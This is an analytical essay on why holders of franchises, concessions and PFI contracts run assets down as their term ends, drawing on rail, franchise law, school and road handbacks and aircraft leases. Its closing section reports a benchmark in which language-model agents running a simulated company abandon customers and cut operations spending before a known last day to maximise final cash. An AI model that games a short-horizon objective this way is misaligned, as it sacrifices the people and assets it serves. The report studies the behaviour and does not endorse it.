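*Essays in cable television*, which uses subscription prices in the American Midwest from 1984 to 1992, reports that cable companies took advantage of customers after deregulation, but less so in several markets where another company might have entered.

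Neeman and Orosel (2004), in *Contestable Licensing*, propose a way to threaten a company with replacement when officials can see bad service but cannot prove it in court. The company keeps its licence unless a rival offers to pay more for it, in which case the company may raise its own offer. If the offers are equal, the regulator keeps the company if it has provided good service and replaces it if it has not.

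Suppose a company earns 10 a year from a licence if it provides good service and 25 if it provides poor service. At 5% interest, providing good service and keeping the licence forever is worth 200 today, while providing poor service and losing the licence after a year is worth about 24. Because the licence has no end date, there is no last year in which neglect is profitable. But this works only if a capable rival is ready to bid at any time and the regulator is willing to replace a bad company.

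### The last years of British franchises

British evidence from after 2000 does not show that operators regularly invested more toward the end of their contracts. But much of it comes from reviews that drew on the industry's experience and did not compare each operator's spending year by year.

Colin Buchanan's *Rail Value for Money Study* (2011), a consultants' report for the government and the rail regulator, included a review of academic research on franchising. The reviewers found no evidence that longer rail franchises worked better, though they warned that the samples were poor. Research on other industries did favour longer franchises. The consultants recommended them for rail too, with a review every five years, because they thought short contracts gave operators too little time to recover their investments.

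The government commissioned another review in 2012, after officials' mistakes forced it to cancel the competition for the West Coast main line. *The Brown Review of the Rail Franchising Programme* (Brown, 2013) concluded that operators find it harder to recover the cost of an investment as their end date approaches. After consulting operators, suppliers, investors and passenger groups, Brown judged this to be "just as much an issue for longer franchises in their last few years" as for short ones. His conclusion suggests that the hope of re-award was not enough to make late investment easy.

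One reason may be that winning a contest depended more on the money offered than on conduct. Brown recommended giving bidders' plans for service quality a weight of 20% to 40% in the final score. Those plans would still be for the next term, so an operator's record in the last one would matter only if it made them more believable. Operators also could not be sure that their franchise would still exist. The original 25 were due to be merged into 17, so two present operators might have to compete for one larger contract.

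Brown wanted most franchises to run for seven to ten years, followed by another three to five if the operator met agreed targets. Unusually for conditional renewal, the government would be able to make an operator continue even if it missed the targets, because an operator losing money might otherwise fail on purpose to leave. He also asked the government to explain how it would calculate payments for investments that outlasted a franchise, which would let operators invest late in a franchise without relying on re-award.

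Some British contracts also discouraged late investment for a reason unrelated to the end date. Under franchises let from 2003, the government made up part of the shortfall if revenue fell too low, usually from the fourth year. An operator on maximum support kept only about 20p of each extra pound. Suppose new ticket gates cost 100 and raise revenue by 60 a year for the franchise's last two years. That revenue would normally be worth about 112 to the operator today, but only 22 under maximum support. Anyone blaming the end date for low investment in these franchises would first need to rule out the support payments.

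### The end of franchising and the limits of re-award

Franchising ended during the pandemic. When passenger numbers collapsed in March 2020, the government took on the operators' revenue and costs and paid them fees to keep services going. In September 2020 it announced that it would not return to franchising. Private companies kept running trains under new contracts, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to bring their services into public ownership.

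By October 2026 the state ran ten of the 14 train operators under contract to the national government, according to the Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026). Great Western Railway is due to follow on 13 December 2026 and Avanti West Coast on 7 March 2027, and the government expects to complete the transfers by the end of 2027. It plans to put trains and track under a new public body, Great British Railways, which will decide case by case whether to buy or lease new trains (Department for Transport, *Great British Railways rolling stock and infrastructure strategy*, 2026).

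The remaining private operators are a poor test of run-down, even though they know when they must leave and have no chance of winning another term. The government bears most of their costs, so they gain little by skimping on repairs.

Railway operators in the late 1990s had much better reasons to invest in the hope of re-award. They could still win the next contract, the regulator had told them that investment would count, and it could easily see a new train. Leasing companies also carried most of the risk that nobody would want the train later, although Great North Eastern Railway could not find one to take that risk on its specialised trains. Cable companies had less to gain from impressing a city that would almost certainly renew them anyway. Even under the best conditions, the hope of re-award probably does less to encourage routine maintenance, much of which happens out of sight in a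 depot.

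## Franchised outlets late in their term

Diners see little of a restaurant's kitchen, just as passengers see little of a train depot, but the franchisor can inspect the kitchen and end the contract early if it finds neglect. Business franchises therefore show how far the threat of early termination can protect an asset, and whether the threat still works when the contract is about to end anyway.

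### How a franchise term runs

In franchising, the grantor is the franchisor and the holder is the franchisee, who pays a fee at the start and then a royalty, usually 5% to 7% of sales according to Iowa State University's *In franchising, playing tough early may support long-term benefits*. Hotel contracts usually last 20 years (Kosová and Sertsios, 2016, *An Empirical Analysis of Self-Enforcement Mechanisms*). Hotel chains commonly send inspectors who pose as guests. A representative of the Crowne Plaza hotel brand said in 2012 that contracts require owners to improve their properties and meet performance goals, and that the brand can mostly expel owners who don't.

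To renew, a franchisee must usually give written notice in time, have kept to the contract, pay a renewal fee, refurbish the outlet and sign the franchisor's current contract, which may have quite different terms (Blumstein, MacPhee and Stern, *What Do I Have to Sign?*, 2026). American courts generally enforce these conditions strictly. In *Payne v. McDonald's Corp.* (1997), a court let McDonald's demand that a franchisee rebuild a restaurant before getting a new term, because the old contract gave no right to renew.

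Many franchisees own their buildings, so at the end of the term the franchisor may get back little except the brand's reputation in that town. A franchisee can damage that reputation by leaving worn carpets in place or using cheaper ingredients, because some dissatisfied customers will avoid the whole chain.

### What a franchisee stands to lose

Franchisees have reason to do too little even when the end date is far away. In an example from *The economics of franchise contracts* (Klein 1995), outlets buy a product from the franchisor for $4.50 and sell it for $5.00, which just covers their costs. One customer would pay only $4.00, but $3.00 worth of personal attention would raise that to $5.00. The outlet won't spend $3.00 to earn 50 cents, although the franchisor would gain from the sale if the product costs less than $1.50 to make. A franchisee with a permanent right would make the same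 choice, so only the additional neglect near the end date counts as run-down.

Klein doubts that a written contract can solve this, because nobody can define good effort precisely enough for a court. The franchisor instead lets the franchisee earn more than it could elsewhere and threatens to take that away. The threat works if

W₂ ≥ W₁

W₁ is the extra profit from neglecting the outlet until the franchisor notices and ends the contract. W₂ is the present value of the extra income the franchisee would earn by complying and staying. Klein cites a study that put W₂ at about half a million dollars for an average McDonald's outlet.

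McDonald's charged new franchisees an initial fee of only $45,000, though it could have charged more. Klein points out that a large fee would not improve a franchisee's behaviour, since the franchisee has already paid it. It could even do harm, because a court might order the franchisor to refund it on termination, and a franchisee who got the full value back would lose nothing by being expelled.

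### The last five years

Suppose an outlet earns its owner 50,000 a year more than the next-best business would, and the franchisor orders a 200,000 refurbishment that would help the brand but bring this outlet no extra profit. If the owner refuses, the franchisor ends the contract at once. With 20 years left, the extra income is worth about 491,000 at an 8% discount rate, so the owner does the work. With five years left, it is worth just under 200,000, and from then on the threat of termination is no longer enough to make the owner refurbish.

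The cutoff works like the one for the pump repair and moves in the same way. If the refurbishment also raised the outlet's own profit by 20,000 a year, the owner would still do it with four years left. If the franchisor took a year to end the contract, the owner would refuse even with six years left.

The franchisor also has less reason to carry out its threat to terminate near the end of the term. Termination costs it royalties and may bring a lawsuit, while waiting a year for the contract to expire costs little. But Min and Kim (2022) argue in *Terminating Franchisees* that expelling one franchisee deters the others, which would still give the franchisor a reason to act.

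Klein thinks the problem could spread back to the beginning of the contract, because both sides can reason backwards from the last year. This argument is weaker where the franchisor can end the contract only for a breach, since the franchisee can count on its income as long as it complies.

### Renewal, resale and several outlets

An owner who could get a new term has more to lose by not refurbishing. The table shows how likely renewal must be for the refurbishment to pay, if the franchisor renews only with owners who did the work. It counts one new 20-year term. The last column assumes that the new contract raises the royalty by two percentage points, which on sales of 1 million takes 20,000 of the extra 50,000 a year.

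| Years left | Extra income the owner would lose | Chance of renewal needed, same terms | Chance needed, higher royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 491,000 | none | none |
| 10 | 336,000 | none | none |
| 4 | 166,000 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 129,000 | 18% | 30% |
| 2 | 89,000 | 26% | 44% |
| 1 | 46,000 | 34% | 56% |

A franchisor that asks for refurbishment only at renewal will probably get it, but the outlet may look shabby until then. With five years left, an owner who expects to renew saves about 64,000 in today's money by postponing the work until renewal. Few owners would refurbish in year 17 if they had to do it again in year 20.

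An owner who plans to retire needs a different reason to keep up standards. Klein's answer is to let the owner sell the outlet, because a buyer pays for its future income. But a buyer who gets only the two years left on the contract has no more reason to refurbish than the seller had. If the franchisor gives the buyer a fresh 20-year contract, a well-kept outlet is worth up to 491,000 and one that needs refurbishing only 291,000, so the seller bears the cost of neglect.

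A franchisee's right to sell an outlet usually depends on the franchisor's consent. In *Keating v. Baskin-Robbins* (2001), the contract let Baskin-Robbins refuse a buyer "arbitrarily and for any reason whatsoever". The company had rejected a buyer for not speaking fluent English, and Blumstein and colleagues report that the court found no breach.

If nobody will take over the outlet, Klein says the franchisor must promise the owner a payment at the end of the term. In the example, an owner with two years left would need about 129,000 on the last day. The franchisor might break that promise once the owner has done the work, so Klein thinks it is believable only if breaking it would cost the franchisor more than paying, for instance by putting people off its other franchises.

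Owning several outlets should also discourage neglect, because the owner has more to lose. Suppose an owner has four outlets like the one in the example, with 2, 7, 12 and 17 years left on their contracts. If the franchisor can end all four contracts because of neglect at one outlet, the owner risks about 1.18 million to save 200,000. The approach is similar to protecting abalone by putting it in the same concession as lobster. It does not help if all the contracts expire together, and there seems to be no study of whether it works.

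### What the evidence covers

Franchisors seem to consider the franchisee's costs when they set the length of a contract. Brickley, Misra and Van Horn (2006), in *Contract Duration*, found in a large set of franchise contracts that terms are longer where the franchisee invests more money and skill. That fits the World Bank's explanation of long infrastructure concessions. But the study did not compare the condition of outlets, so it cannot show how owners behave at the end of a term. In the example, the threat of termination fails for the last five years whether the contract runs for 10 years or 20.

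Kosová and Sertsios come closer to testing Klein's condition, using data on 5,547 franchised hotels that opened in the United States between 2000 and 2008. Hotels more than 1,500 miles from the franchisor's headquarters are harder to inspect, so the franchisor should want their owners to have more to lose. These hotels had two or three more rooms than others (the average was 92) and were 21% more likely to belong to a high-quality brand. They also earned more, mostly because of their size and quality. Hotels that the chains managed with their own staff showed no such pattern, so it is unlikely to reflect a general tendency to build better hotels far from headquarters.

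The study followed each hotel for about four years on average. None had opened before 2000 and the data end in 2008, so no hotel had reached the middle of a 20-year contract. The study measured revenue, not upkeep.

Its figures for the cost of changing brands are still useful for analysing the final years. A hotel that changes brands loses slightly more than two months' revenue, and renovating an average one costs about $316,000 to $868,000. An owner who will leave at expiry has to pay these costs anyway, so if they total $600,000, expulsion one year early costs that owner only about $44,000, the interest on paying a year sooner. An owner who hoped to stay for good would lose the whole $600,000. As in Klein's condition, the threat of expulsion stays strong near the end of the term only for owners who want to renew and expect to.

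No published study seems to track inspection scores, customer ratings or maintenance spending as franchise contracts near expiry. Franchisors inspect outlets throughout the term, so they have the inspection scores. A good test would compare outlets that opened in the same year under contracts of different lengths, so that the buildings were equally old. It would also need to separate owners who had already been promised renewal from those who had not.

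### Trading on after expiry

Some franchisees keep operating after their contract expires without signing a new one. Caron, Dance and Goldman (2024), in *It Expired When?*, find that American courts often treat the two sides as having agreed to a new contract by their conduct, usually on the old terms. In *AmeriSpec v. Omni Enterprises* (2018), a franchisee kept operating for nearly three years after its contract expired, then reopened under another brand, announcing "New Name, Same Team!" The court held that the old contract's terms still bound the franchisee, including the duties that apply when a franchisee leaves.

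Other terms can lapse when a contract expires. In a 2022 Illinois case, a vehicle dealer's expired contract had barred the manufacturer from appointing another dealer within 75 miles. The manufacturer appointed one 16 miles away, and the court found no sign that the two sides had agreed to keep the restriction.

A franchisor can also end the arrangement almost by accident. In *Donut Holdings v. Risberg* (2016), the franchisee kept paying royalties for five years after its contract expired in 2004, then stopped. The franchisor wrote to say that the contract had expired and to remind the franchisee of its duties on leaving. Nebraska's supreme court agreed that this letter had ended the implied contract, so the franchisor could not collect royalties under it for later years, even though the outlet kept using the franchisor's system.

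Such a franchisee has no known last year, which should remove the rush to cut costs before a fixed date. But it may also doubt that the arrangement will last. If there is a 10% chance each year that the arrangement will end, the extra 50,000 a year in the earlier example is worth about 250,000, enough to justify the refurbishment. At 20% it is worth about 143,000, and the owner would refuse to refurbish in any year.

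### When the franchisor exploits renewal

Zupan asked whether cable companies took advantage of cities at renewal, but in business franchising the complaint is usually that the franchisor takes advantage of the franchisee, who has already paid for the outlet and built up its business. Blumstein and colleagues, writing for the franchise industry's trade association, acknowledge that renewal is often a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In *Terrier v. HCA Franchise Corporation* (2022), the contract allowed renewal on terms that included higher royalties and a smaller protected territory, and the court found no bad faith in the franchisor's insistence on new terms.

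*The Balance of Power in Franchising* (Atz, Eliason and colleagues, 2026) examines the contracts of 4,500 American chains from 2009 to 2024. The share of chains offering exclusive territories fell from a majority to about 20%. Bans on running a competing business after the contract ends became almost universal. Fees rose as franchisees lost control, and complaints to the federal regulator did not fall, which suggests that franchisors did not compensate franchisees for the loss. The study covers contracts in general, but a franchisee who must sign the current form to renew will get the newer terms.

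A ban on competing encourages late upkeep because it makes the franchisee's next-best business worse, so the franchisee has more to lose by being expelled. Higher royalties have the opposite effect because they leave it with less to lose. In the table, an owner with two years left needs a 26% chance of renewal for upkeep to be worthwhile, and raising the royalty by two percentage points increases that to 44%. A franchisor that takes more at renewal therefore has less leverage over franchisees in their final years.

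Courts have occasionally intervened. In the Vylene case (1996), an appeals court held that a franchisor had failed to negotiate a renewal in good faith, but the contract had promised negotiation, and Oates and Byers, in *Is This Really the End?*, regard the ruling as an outlier. Legislation goes further in eighteen states, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, where laws limit a franchisor's freedom to refuse renewal and many require a good reason. In 2002 a federal court in New Jersey took the view that only a substantial breach by the franchisee counted as a good reason, and that refusing to sign a new contract was not such a breach.

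Klein objects that laws requiring a good reason to end a franchise let franchisees neglect their outlets for longer before the franchisor can act. He cites evidence that franchising is less common in states with such laws. Near expiry, though, these laws may help, because in effect they entitle the franchisee to renewal unless the franchisor has a good reason to refuse.

A renewal contract may also be a franchisee's last. When franchisees of the American menswear chain Jos. A. Bank asked to renew in 2015, the company offered a contract with no further right of renewal. The court did not decide whether the company could do this. If it can, a franchisee who signs such a contract has no promised new term to protect in the final five years.

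## Whether inspections and withheld payments secure infrastructure at handback

A franchisee that signs a contract with no right of renewal knows it is in its last term. Companies that run public buildings under Britain's private finance initiative (PFI) are usually in that position from the first day, because few of their contracts allow an extension. The authority that gets the building back can protect itself mainly by inspecting it and withholding some of its payments to the company.

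### Who builds, who pays and who gets the building back

From the 1990s until 2018, British public bodies signed PFI contracts for schools, hospitals, roads and prisons. For each project, investors set up a company (the holder) that borrows money, builds the asset and maintains it for 25 to 30 years, often through subcontractors. A public authority (the grantor), such as a council or a hospital trust, pays the company a regular charge that covers the debt, the upkeep and any services such as cleaning. In most contracts the asset goes to the authority at the end. In *The disorderly return of PFI assets risks disruption to public services*, the think tank Institute for Government compares the arrangement to a mortgage combined with a lease that makes one side responsible for all repairs.

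The authority pays for upkeep throughout the term, so it should get the building back in good order. But the charge usually stays the same whether or not the company spends its maintenance budget, and investors receive whatever is left at the end. In the earlier pump example, a holder with two years left who skipped a repair costing 100 lost fuel savings of 56. A PFI company that skips a roof repair in its last year may lose nothing, as long as the building stays open.

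For most of the term, the lending banks also monitor the company, because it may lose part of the charge that repays them if it neglects the building. The company typically finishes repaying the banks one or two years before the contract ends, so they stop monitoring it when it has the most to gain from neglect.

### What authorities told the auditors in 2020

The main evidence on how this has worked comes from *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. The office surveyed the authorities behind 107 English contracts, of which 18 had expired and the rest were due to end within about seven years. It received 75 replies, 15 of them about expired contracts. In nine cases the authority had taken the asset back, and in four of those it was dissatisfied with its condition.

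Even if the nine cases were a random sample, the true share of dissatisfied authorities could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The auditors collected opinions but did not inspect the buildings, and some authorities may have expected more than their contracts promised.

The survey also had no comparison group. One authority in the report had around £90 million of overdue maintenance in the schools it ran itself. A permanent public owner can also neglect its buildings if its budget is too small, so a PFI school in poor condition may be no worse than one the authority runs itself. This comparison has limited importance for the taxpayer, because the authority has already paid for the PFI school's upkeep.

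About 35% of the authorities surveyed said they lacked adequate rights to monitor the maintenance programme, which the company generally reviews and reports on itself under PFI contracts. More than half kept no register of the assets covered by the contract. Of the 52 that tracked the yearly maintenance programme, 12 could not tell the National Audit Office whether the company had done the planned work. At one school, the company refused to let the authority's surveyors into key areas.

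The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, a government body, reviewed 52 PFI contracts between summer 2020 and spring 2021 and rated each from green to red by how ready the public authority was for the contract to end. According to its *Phase 1 PFI Expiry Health Checks Learnings Report*, 19 of the 21 contracts ending before 2025 were amber or worse. Most authorities believed their PFI buildings were in good condition, but the reviewers suspected that the authorities had too little survey data and were comparing these buildings with their own, which were typically in poorer condition.

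### From the condition standard to the final certificate

*Preparing for PFI contract expiry*, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's 2022 guidance, treats handback as a seven-year project and sets out the usual steps.

Securing infrastructure at handback starts with the condition standard, the part of the contract that describes the state the asset must be returned in. A standard might require every lift to have five years of working life left. About a quarter of the contracts in the 2020 survey did not mention condition, and around 70% of the authorities in the later review thought their terms unclear. The parties can fix vague terms by agreement. Eight road contracts required some assets to have a certain remaining life but did not explain how to calculate it. The public company that runs England's main roads, now called National Highways, worked out a method at its own expense and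 drew up a memorandum for the project companies to sign.

The next step is a survey of the asset. Most contracts provide for a final survey, typically 18 to 24 months before the end, and the guidance recommends an earlier one at least five years before the end. It suggests that the authority and the company appoint the surveyor together, so that both can rely on the findings and are less likely to dispute them. An authority that hires its own surveyor has an expert on its side in later negotiations, but in one case in the auditors' report the company disputed that surveyor's findings.

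The survey produces a priced list of repairs. The company should turn the early survey's list into a five-year plan of work, and the final survey shows what remains. The company also needs access to do the work. A school can close a classroom in August, but a hospital operates all year, and one hospital's contract manager holds monthly meetings to decide which areas can close and when.

Some repairs on the list may not be worth doing. In an example from the guidance, the contract requires the company to replace three gas boilers for £40,000 just before handback, but the authority would scrap them for heat pumps to meet a carbon target a few years later. Heat pumps cost £60,000, so the authority could pay the extra £20,000 and have the company install them instead. CIOB's *PFI contract expiry*, an article from Britain's professional body for construction managers, reports that authorities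 with a clear plan for the building often negotiate better settlements of this kind.

If repairs are outstanding, the authority may withhold part of the regular charge in the final years as retention money. Once the company has finished the work, an independent expert can certify that the asset meets the standard, and the authority releases the money.

One reason to start seven years ahead is practical. Major building works tend to fall due between five and seven years before the end of the contract, and surveying and repairing a large hospital takes years. The company's finances are an equally important reason. Seven years out, it still has reserves and years of payments to come, and its banks still want it to meet its obligations. After the contract ends, the company usually pays out its remaining cash and closes.

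### How much money the authority has to hold

Suppose the repairs would cost the company £8 million and the final survey has an 80% chance of finding that they are needed. If the company skips the work, it saves £8 million but risks losing the retention money. To remove this incentive, the authority has to hold £10 million, because an 80% chance of losing that sum costs the company £8 million on average. If the authority holds only £6 million, the company loses £4.8 million on average, so skipping the work gains it £3.2 million.

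To deter a company from skipping maintenance, the authority must withhold at least the cost of the work divided by the chance of detection, as with a logger's performance bond. This assumes that the company forfeits the whole sum when the survey finds the defects. Under a typical retention fund, the authority spends what the repairs cost and returns the rest, which weakens the deterrent.

| Money held, £ million | If the survey finds the defects | Company's average loss | Gain from skipping the repairs |
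|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Authority keeps it all | 8.0 | 0 |
| 10 | Authority spends 8 and returns 2 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | Authority keeps it all | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 3.2 | Authority keeps it all | 2.6 | 5.4 |

In the second row, the company can lose no more than the repairs would have cost it, so it gains from skipping them whenever this might go unnoticed. Withholding more money would not help. The threat would work if the authority could charge what it costs a public body to hire contractors at short notice. If that were £10 million, the first row would apply.

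Better inspection is the other remedy. If the authority surveys twice, and each survey independently has an 80% chance of finding the defects, both will miss them only 4% of the time. The sum it needs to withhold then falls from £10 million to about £8.3 million. Two surveyors may well miss the same buried pipe, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The authority may also run out of payments to withhold. Suppose the charge is £1 million a month and the final survey takes place 18 months before the contract ends. If the company contests the findings, the formal procedure can take at least ten months, which was the minimum in one contract the auditors reviewed. The authority could then withhold at most £8 million from the eight remaining payments. If the survey took place twelve months before the end, it could withhold at most £2 million. About a third of the authorities in the 2020 survey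 expected their final survey to take place less than twelve months before the end.

Of the 59 contracts in the survey under which some or all of the assets return to the public, 28 provided for a retention fund and 21 did not. For the other ten, the authority did not know. Among the 28, 11 authorities expected the fund to be big enough and ten thought it would be too small.

Authorities without a fund rely mainly on deducting money from the regular charge when service is bad. One school contract manager told the auditors that the contract allowed deductions only if the service failed or the building was unusable. Under those terms, a rotting roof would not lead to a deduction until it leaked.

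The auditors found only one contract protected by a performance bond. The bond lasts for five years after the contract ends, and the authority can use it to pay for repairs to defects that turn out to be the old company's fault. Once the authority has released the retention money, a bond like this still covers defects that the surveyors missed.

### Eight English roads

National Highways has published the most detailed figures on a handback. Eight of its road contracts, all from the 1990s, end in 2026 and 2027, adding about 10% to the network it runs directly. The contracts require joint inspections, and National Highways (2026) says it decided in 2018 to seek outside technical help with them.

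*Updated advice on DBFO handback* (2025), a report by the consultancy CEPA for the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes the handback process. National Highways first estimated from paper records that the roads might need £568 million of work. The project companies then inspected the roads. For each item, either the inspection showed that the road did not need the work, the company agreed to do it, or the two sides agreed on a sum for National Highways to hold back.

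By September 2025 they had settled £333 million of the total, and £167 million was still unresolved. By June 2024, inspections had ruled out £264 million of possible work, a little under half of the total, and finished repairs accounted for only about £8 million. A large part of the original estimate therefore reflected how little National Highways knew about the condition of the roads.

The retention rules for these roads are weak by the arithmetic above. The contracts cap retention money at 40% of the cost of the work needed. For £8 million of repairs the cap is £3.2 million, as in the last row of the table, so a company would gain £4.8 million by leaving the work undone even if the defects were certain to be found. In 2024 CEPA put the possible shortfall at roughly £100 million, though it expected the figure to shrink.

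Even so, the companies appeared to be agreeing to do the repairs, and had finished some of them. They still owe any repair costs that the retention money does not cover, and National Highways could try to claim these before the companies close. The companies' owners may also care about their other PFI contracts. The government has signed no new PFI deals since 2018, so owners have none to compete for, but the ten largest investors own more than half of the existing contracts and will deal with the same officials at many more handbacks.

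Four roads had returned by the end of March 2026 and a fifth followed in June, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, which judged that the other three were on course. Returning on time does not show that a road is in good condition. National Highways has planned £211 million of renewals on the eight roads by 2031, including £159 million for road surfaces and £48 million for drains, but it calculated these sums by assuming that the roads resemble the rest of its network. CEPA found this reasonable for surfaces, which need frequent work anyway, but less reasonable for drains. It recommended that National Highways report the unresolved defects and the money held for each road. Those reports would show far better than the budget whether the companies had run the roads down.

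France faces the same problem on a larger scale, as the concessions for most of its toll motorways expire between 2031 and 2036. The companies must return the roads in good condition, and the contracts require the state to draw up a maintenance and renewal programme seven years before the end, the same lead time that British guidance recommends. But drivers pay the French companies directly, so the state has no regular payments to withhold. It needs a deposit, a guarantee or a claim on the tolls for the same leverage.

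### Eighty-eight schools in Stoke-on-Trent

The largest English school contract ended badly in October 2025. Stoke-on-Trent City Council had signed it in 2000 with Transform Schools (Stoke), a project company that maintained 88 schools and ultimately belonged to Innisfree, a large investor in PFI projects.

Surveys in 2021 and 2024 rated the schools in Stoke-on-Trent City Council's 25-year repair contract amber/red, meaning they needed major work. By February 2025, 42 of the schools were withholding their payments, and the council had threatened 35 of them with legal action, according to the BBC's *Schools describe 'astronomical' bills as 25-year repair contract breaks down*. In April the council offered up to £3.5 million of its own money to finish repairs the company left undone. Eight days before the contract ended, the council's *The work goes on* (2025) put the repairs identified by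 survey at £23.6 million. The company had finished £16.6 million of them and another £2.1 million awaited checks, leaving £4.9 million unfinished.

In November the company began to go into liquidation. In a BBC investigation, *Pupils left shivering during exams as PFI contract ends*, Jeffreys and Rhodes reported that the heating at one school had stayed broken during mock exams, and they saw pupils there wearing coats in class. The council said it had withheld £8 million from the company. The BBC understood that Innisfree, which had drawn significant dividends over the years, had declined a request to put money back into the company.

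The company had £8 million at stake and £4.9 million of repairs to do, but it also had debts. Equans, its main subcontractor, says the company still owed it £5 million. Paying for the remaining repairs and settling that debt could have cost more than £8 million, so the investors may have found it cheaper to walk away. Withholding money puts pressure on a company only while it has more to gain by carrying on than by closing, and each withheld payment leaves it with less cash for the work.

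The money still served as insurance. In *Stoke-on-Trent City Council to carry out £14.8m of school repairs* (2026), Corrigan reported that the council planned to do about 8,500 outstanding jobs by September 2027, using an £8 million capital fund and £6.8 million left in the project's own fund. The £14.8 million total is about three times the £4.9 million of work left on the surveyed list. Part of the difference comes from small jobs and from work the council decided to do even though the company had argued it was not responsible for it.

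It is harder to tell how much of the neglect was caused by the approaching end date. Jeffreys and Rhodes heard allegations that work slowed markedly in the final year and that the company's side marked unfinished jobs as finished. A representative of one school trust said repairs were "stacking up" in that year. But schools had struggled to get basic repairs done long before then, and one school's swimming pool had been shut since 2022. Equans blamed a rule that the project company had to approve any job costing more than £250. Some of these problems would have occurred in year 10 of the contract as well as in year 25.

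### Other handbacks and the new guidance

Stoke may be unusual. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton's *Moving the PPP conversation from contract expiry to new endeavours* notes that about ten contracts were due to end in 2025 and only one or two got bad press, and it infers that the vast majority went well. That is weak evidence, because a leaking roof discovered a year later rarely makes the news. Nobody seems to have published the condition of all the assets returned since 2020, so the nine replies to the auditors remain the only systematic count, though a poor one. Forecasts of the number of contracts ending in 2026 range from 21 to 33, compared with about ten due to end in 2025.

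Government advice has changed in response. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *PFI Asset Condition Playbook* (2025) warns that companies may invest too little in the final years and provides a standard specification for the condition survey. According to the lawyer Martin (2025), it aims to have the authority and the company commission one survey together. This may reduce disputes about what the surveyor should have examined, but it cannot add a condition standard to a contract that lacks one or increase the retention fund.

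Authorities also lack experience. Auditors counted 328 authorities with PFI contracts, of which 182 had only one, so most will go through a handback only once, facing investors who have done it before. Matthew Vickerstaff, then deputy head of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, told MPs at the 2021 hearing *Managing the expiry of PFI contracts* that the public sector did not have enough people with the necessary skills.

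Investors think authorities can also press too hard. Their trade association, in a survey of its members covered by Local Government Lawyer's *Warnings issued over “adversarial approach to contract management” ahead of PFI expiry*, warned that confrontation would damage the return of some 150 assets and increase legal costs. The association has an interest in gentler enforcement, but disputes are costly. At Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Greenwich, the hospital trust and the project company have been in dispute since February 2026 over deductions from the charge, and the trust broke off settlement talks in July, according to Meridian Hospital Company's *Litigation*, a notice to the company's bondholders. That dispute concerns payments during the contract rather than handback, but an authority that withholds money in the final years can expect a similar one.

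### Why aircraft leases do it differently

An airline may return a leased plane before its engines are due for an overhaul, which costs millions of dollars. Leasing companies often collect a maintenance reserve to cover this, an extra payment for every hour the plane flies. Suppose an overhaul costs $4 million and an engine needs one every 20,000 hours. The airline pays $200 an hour. If it returns the plane 15,000 hours after the last overhaul, it has paid $3 million for the three-quarters of the engine's life that it used, and the next airline pays the remaining $1 million. When an overhaul falls due during the lease, the airline has the work done and claims the cost from the reserve.

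The approaching end of an aircraft lease hardly changes the airline's incentives, because the airline pays the leasing company for wear as it happens and has no large bill to avoid in the final year. The leasing company holds these payments, so it still has them if the airline goes bankrupt. In a PFI contract, by contrast, the project company holds the maintenance fund, and its investors keep whatever it does not spend.

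Even with a reserve, an airline may be tempted to fly the engine hard. That might wear it out in 16,000 hours, when the reserve would hold only $3.2 million. Leases therefore often set higher rates for short flights, which involve more take-offs, and still require an inspection when the plane is returned. Some financially strong airlines promise to settle up at the end instead of making hourly payments, which brings back the risk that they will not pay.

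Wear is much harder to measure in a hospital than in an aircraft engine. Airlines have to log every flight for safety reasons, and the hours flown are a good guide to an engine's wear. No single number tracks a hospital's wear, because the roof ages with the weather, the lifts with use and the pipes with the chemistry of the water. An engine overhaul is also a standard job with a known price, while the schools in Stoke needed some 8,500 separate repairs. Aviation rules ground a plane that has missed its overhaul, but a hospital with a neglected roof goes on treating patients. An airline can also fit a spare engine during the overhaul, whereas a hospital has to close a ward.

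Hospital lifts, boilers and emergency generators can record how much they run, so the authority could charge the company for each hour of use and refund the money when the company replaces them, much as aircraft lessors do for engine overhauls. For the rest of the building, the authority could hold the maintenance fund itself and release money only for finished work, so that investors would gain nothing by leaving a roof unrepaired. But if the fund paid whatever the repairs cost, the company would have less reason to build a roof that lasts. This would weaken one of the main arguments for the private finance initiative (PFI), which was that the builder would bear the later costs of its own work.

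## How AI agents treat an asset when they know the end date

An authority can put pressure on the investors behind a PFI company by withholding some of the money they have in the project, but an AI agent has no money of its own. Such an agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a long task through a series of actions, such as setting a price or sending an email. It works towards whatever objective its user has written. If the objective is the cash balance on a certain day, the agent would probably stop spending on anything that pays off after that day.

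In a real concession, the holder would be the firm that deployed the AI agent, and the agent would run the asset on the firm's behalf. Most evidence on how agents behave near a known end date comes from simulated businesses and simple games.

### A simulated company with a last day

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts 16 language models in charge of a simulated company that sells software subscriptions. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company for 500 days, choosing prices, advertising, product development and customer support. Bankruptcy ends the run early. The score is the cash left at the end, so customers, product quality and reputation add nothing to it on the last day.

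Chen and colleagues analysed the best of each model's three runs. Only three models finished that run with more than the $1 million they started with, and a simple set of fixed rules that used no AI beat every model.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that went bankrupt | Customers in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | A fairly small number, kept into the last week |
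| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | Rapid early growth, then none by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | Many early on, then none from the middle of the run |
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | – | Not reported |

Chen and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 as turning to "harvesting" after its early growth. It built up a cash cushion and then became passive.

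Claude Fable 5 kept its customers but also planned for the end. On day 469 it wrote a script to forecast the company's cash over the last five weeks. The script included a budget for operations, which in this simulation pays for customer support and a reliable service, and the payments due from customers, who pay every 30 days.

| Week | Planned spending on operations | Customer payments still due at the start of the week |
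|---|---|---|
| 68 | $35,000 | 8,626 |
| 69 | $28,000 | 6,559 |
| 70 | $28,000 | 4,952 |
| 71 | $14,000 | 4,627 |
| 72 | $7,000 | 2,327 |

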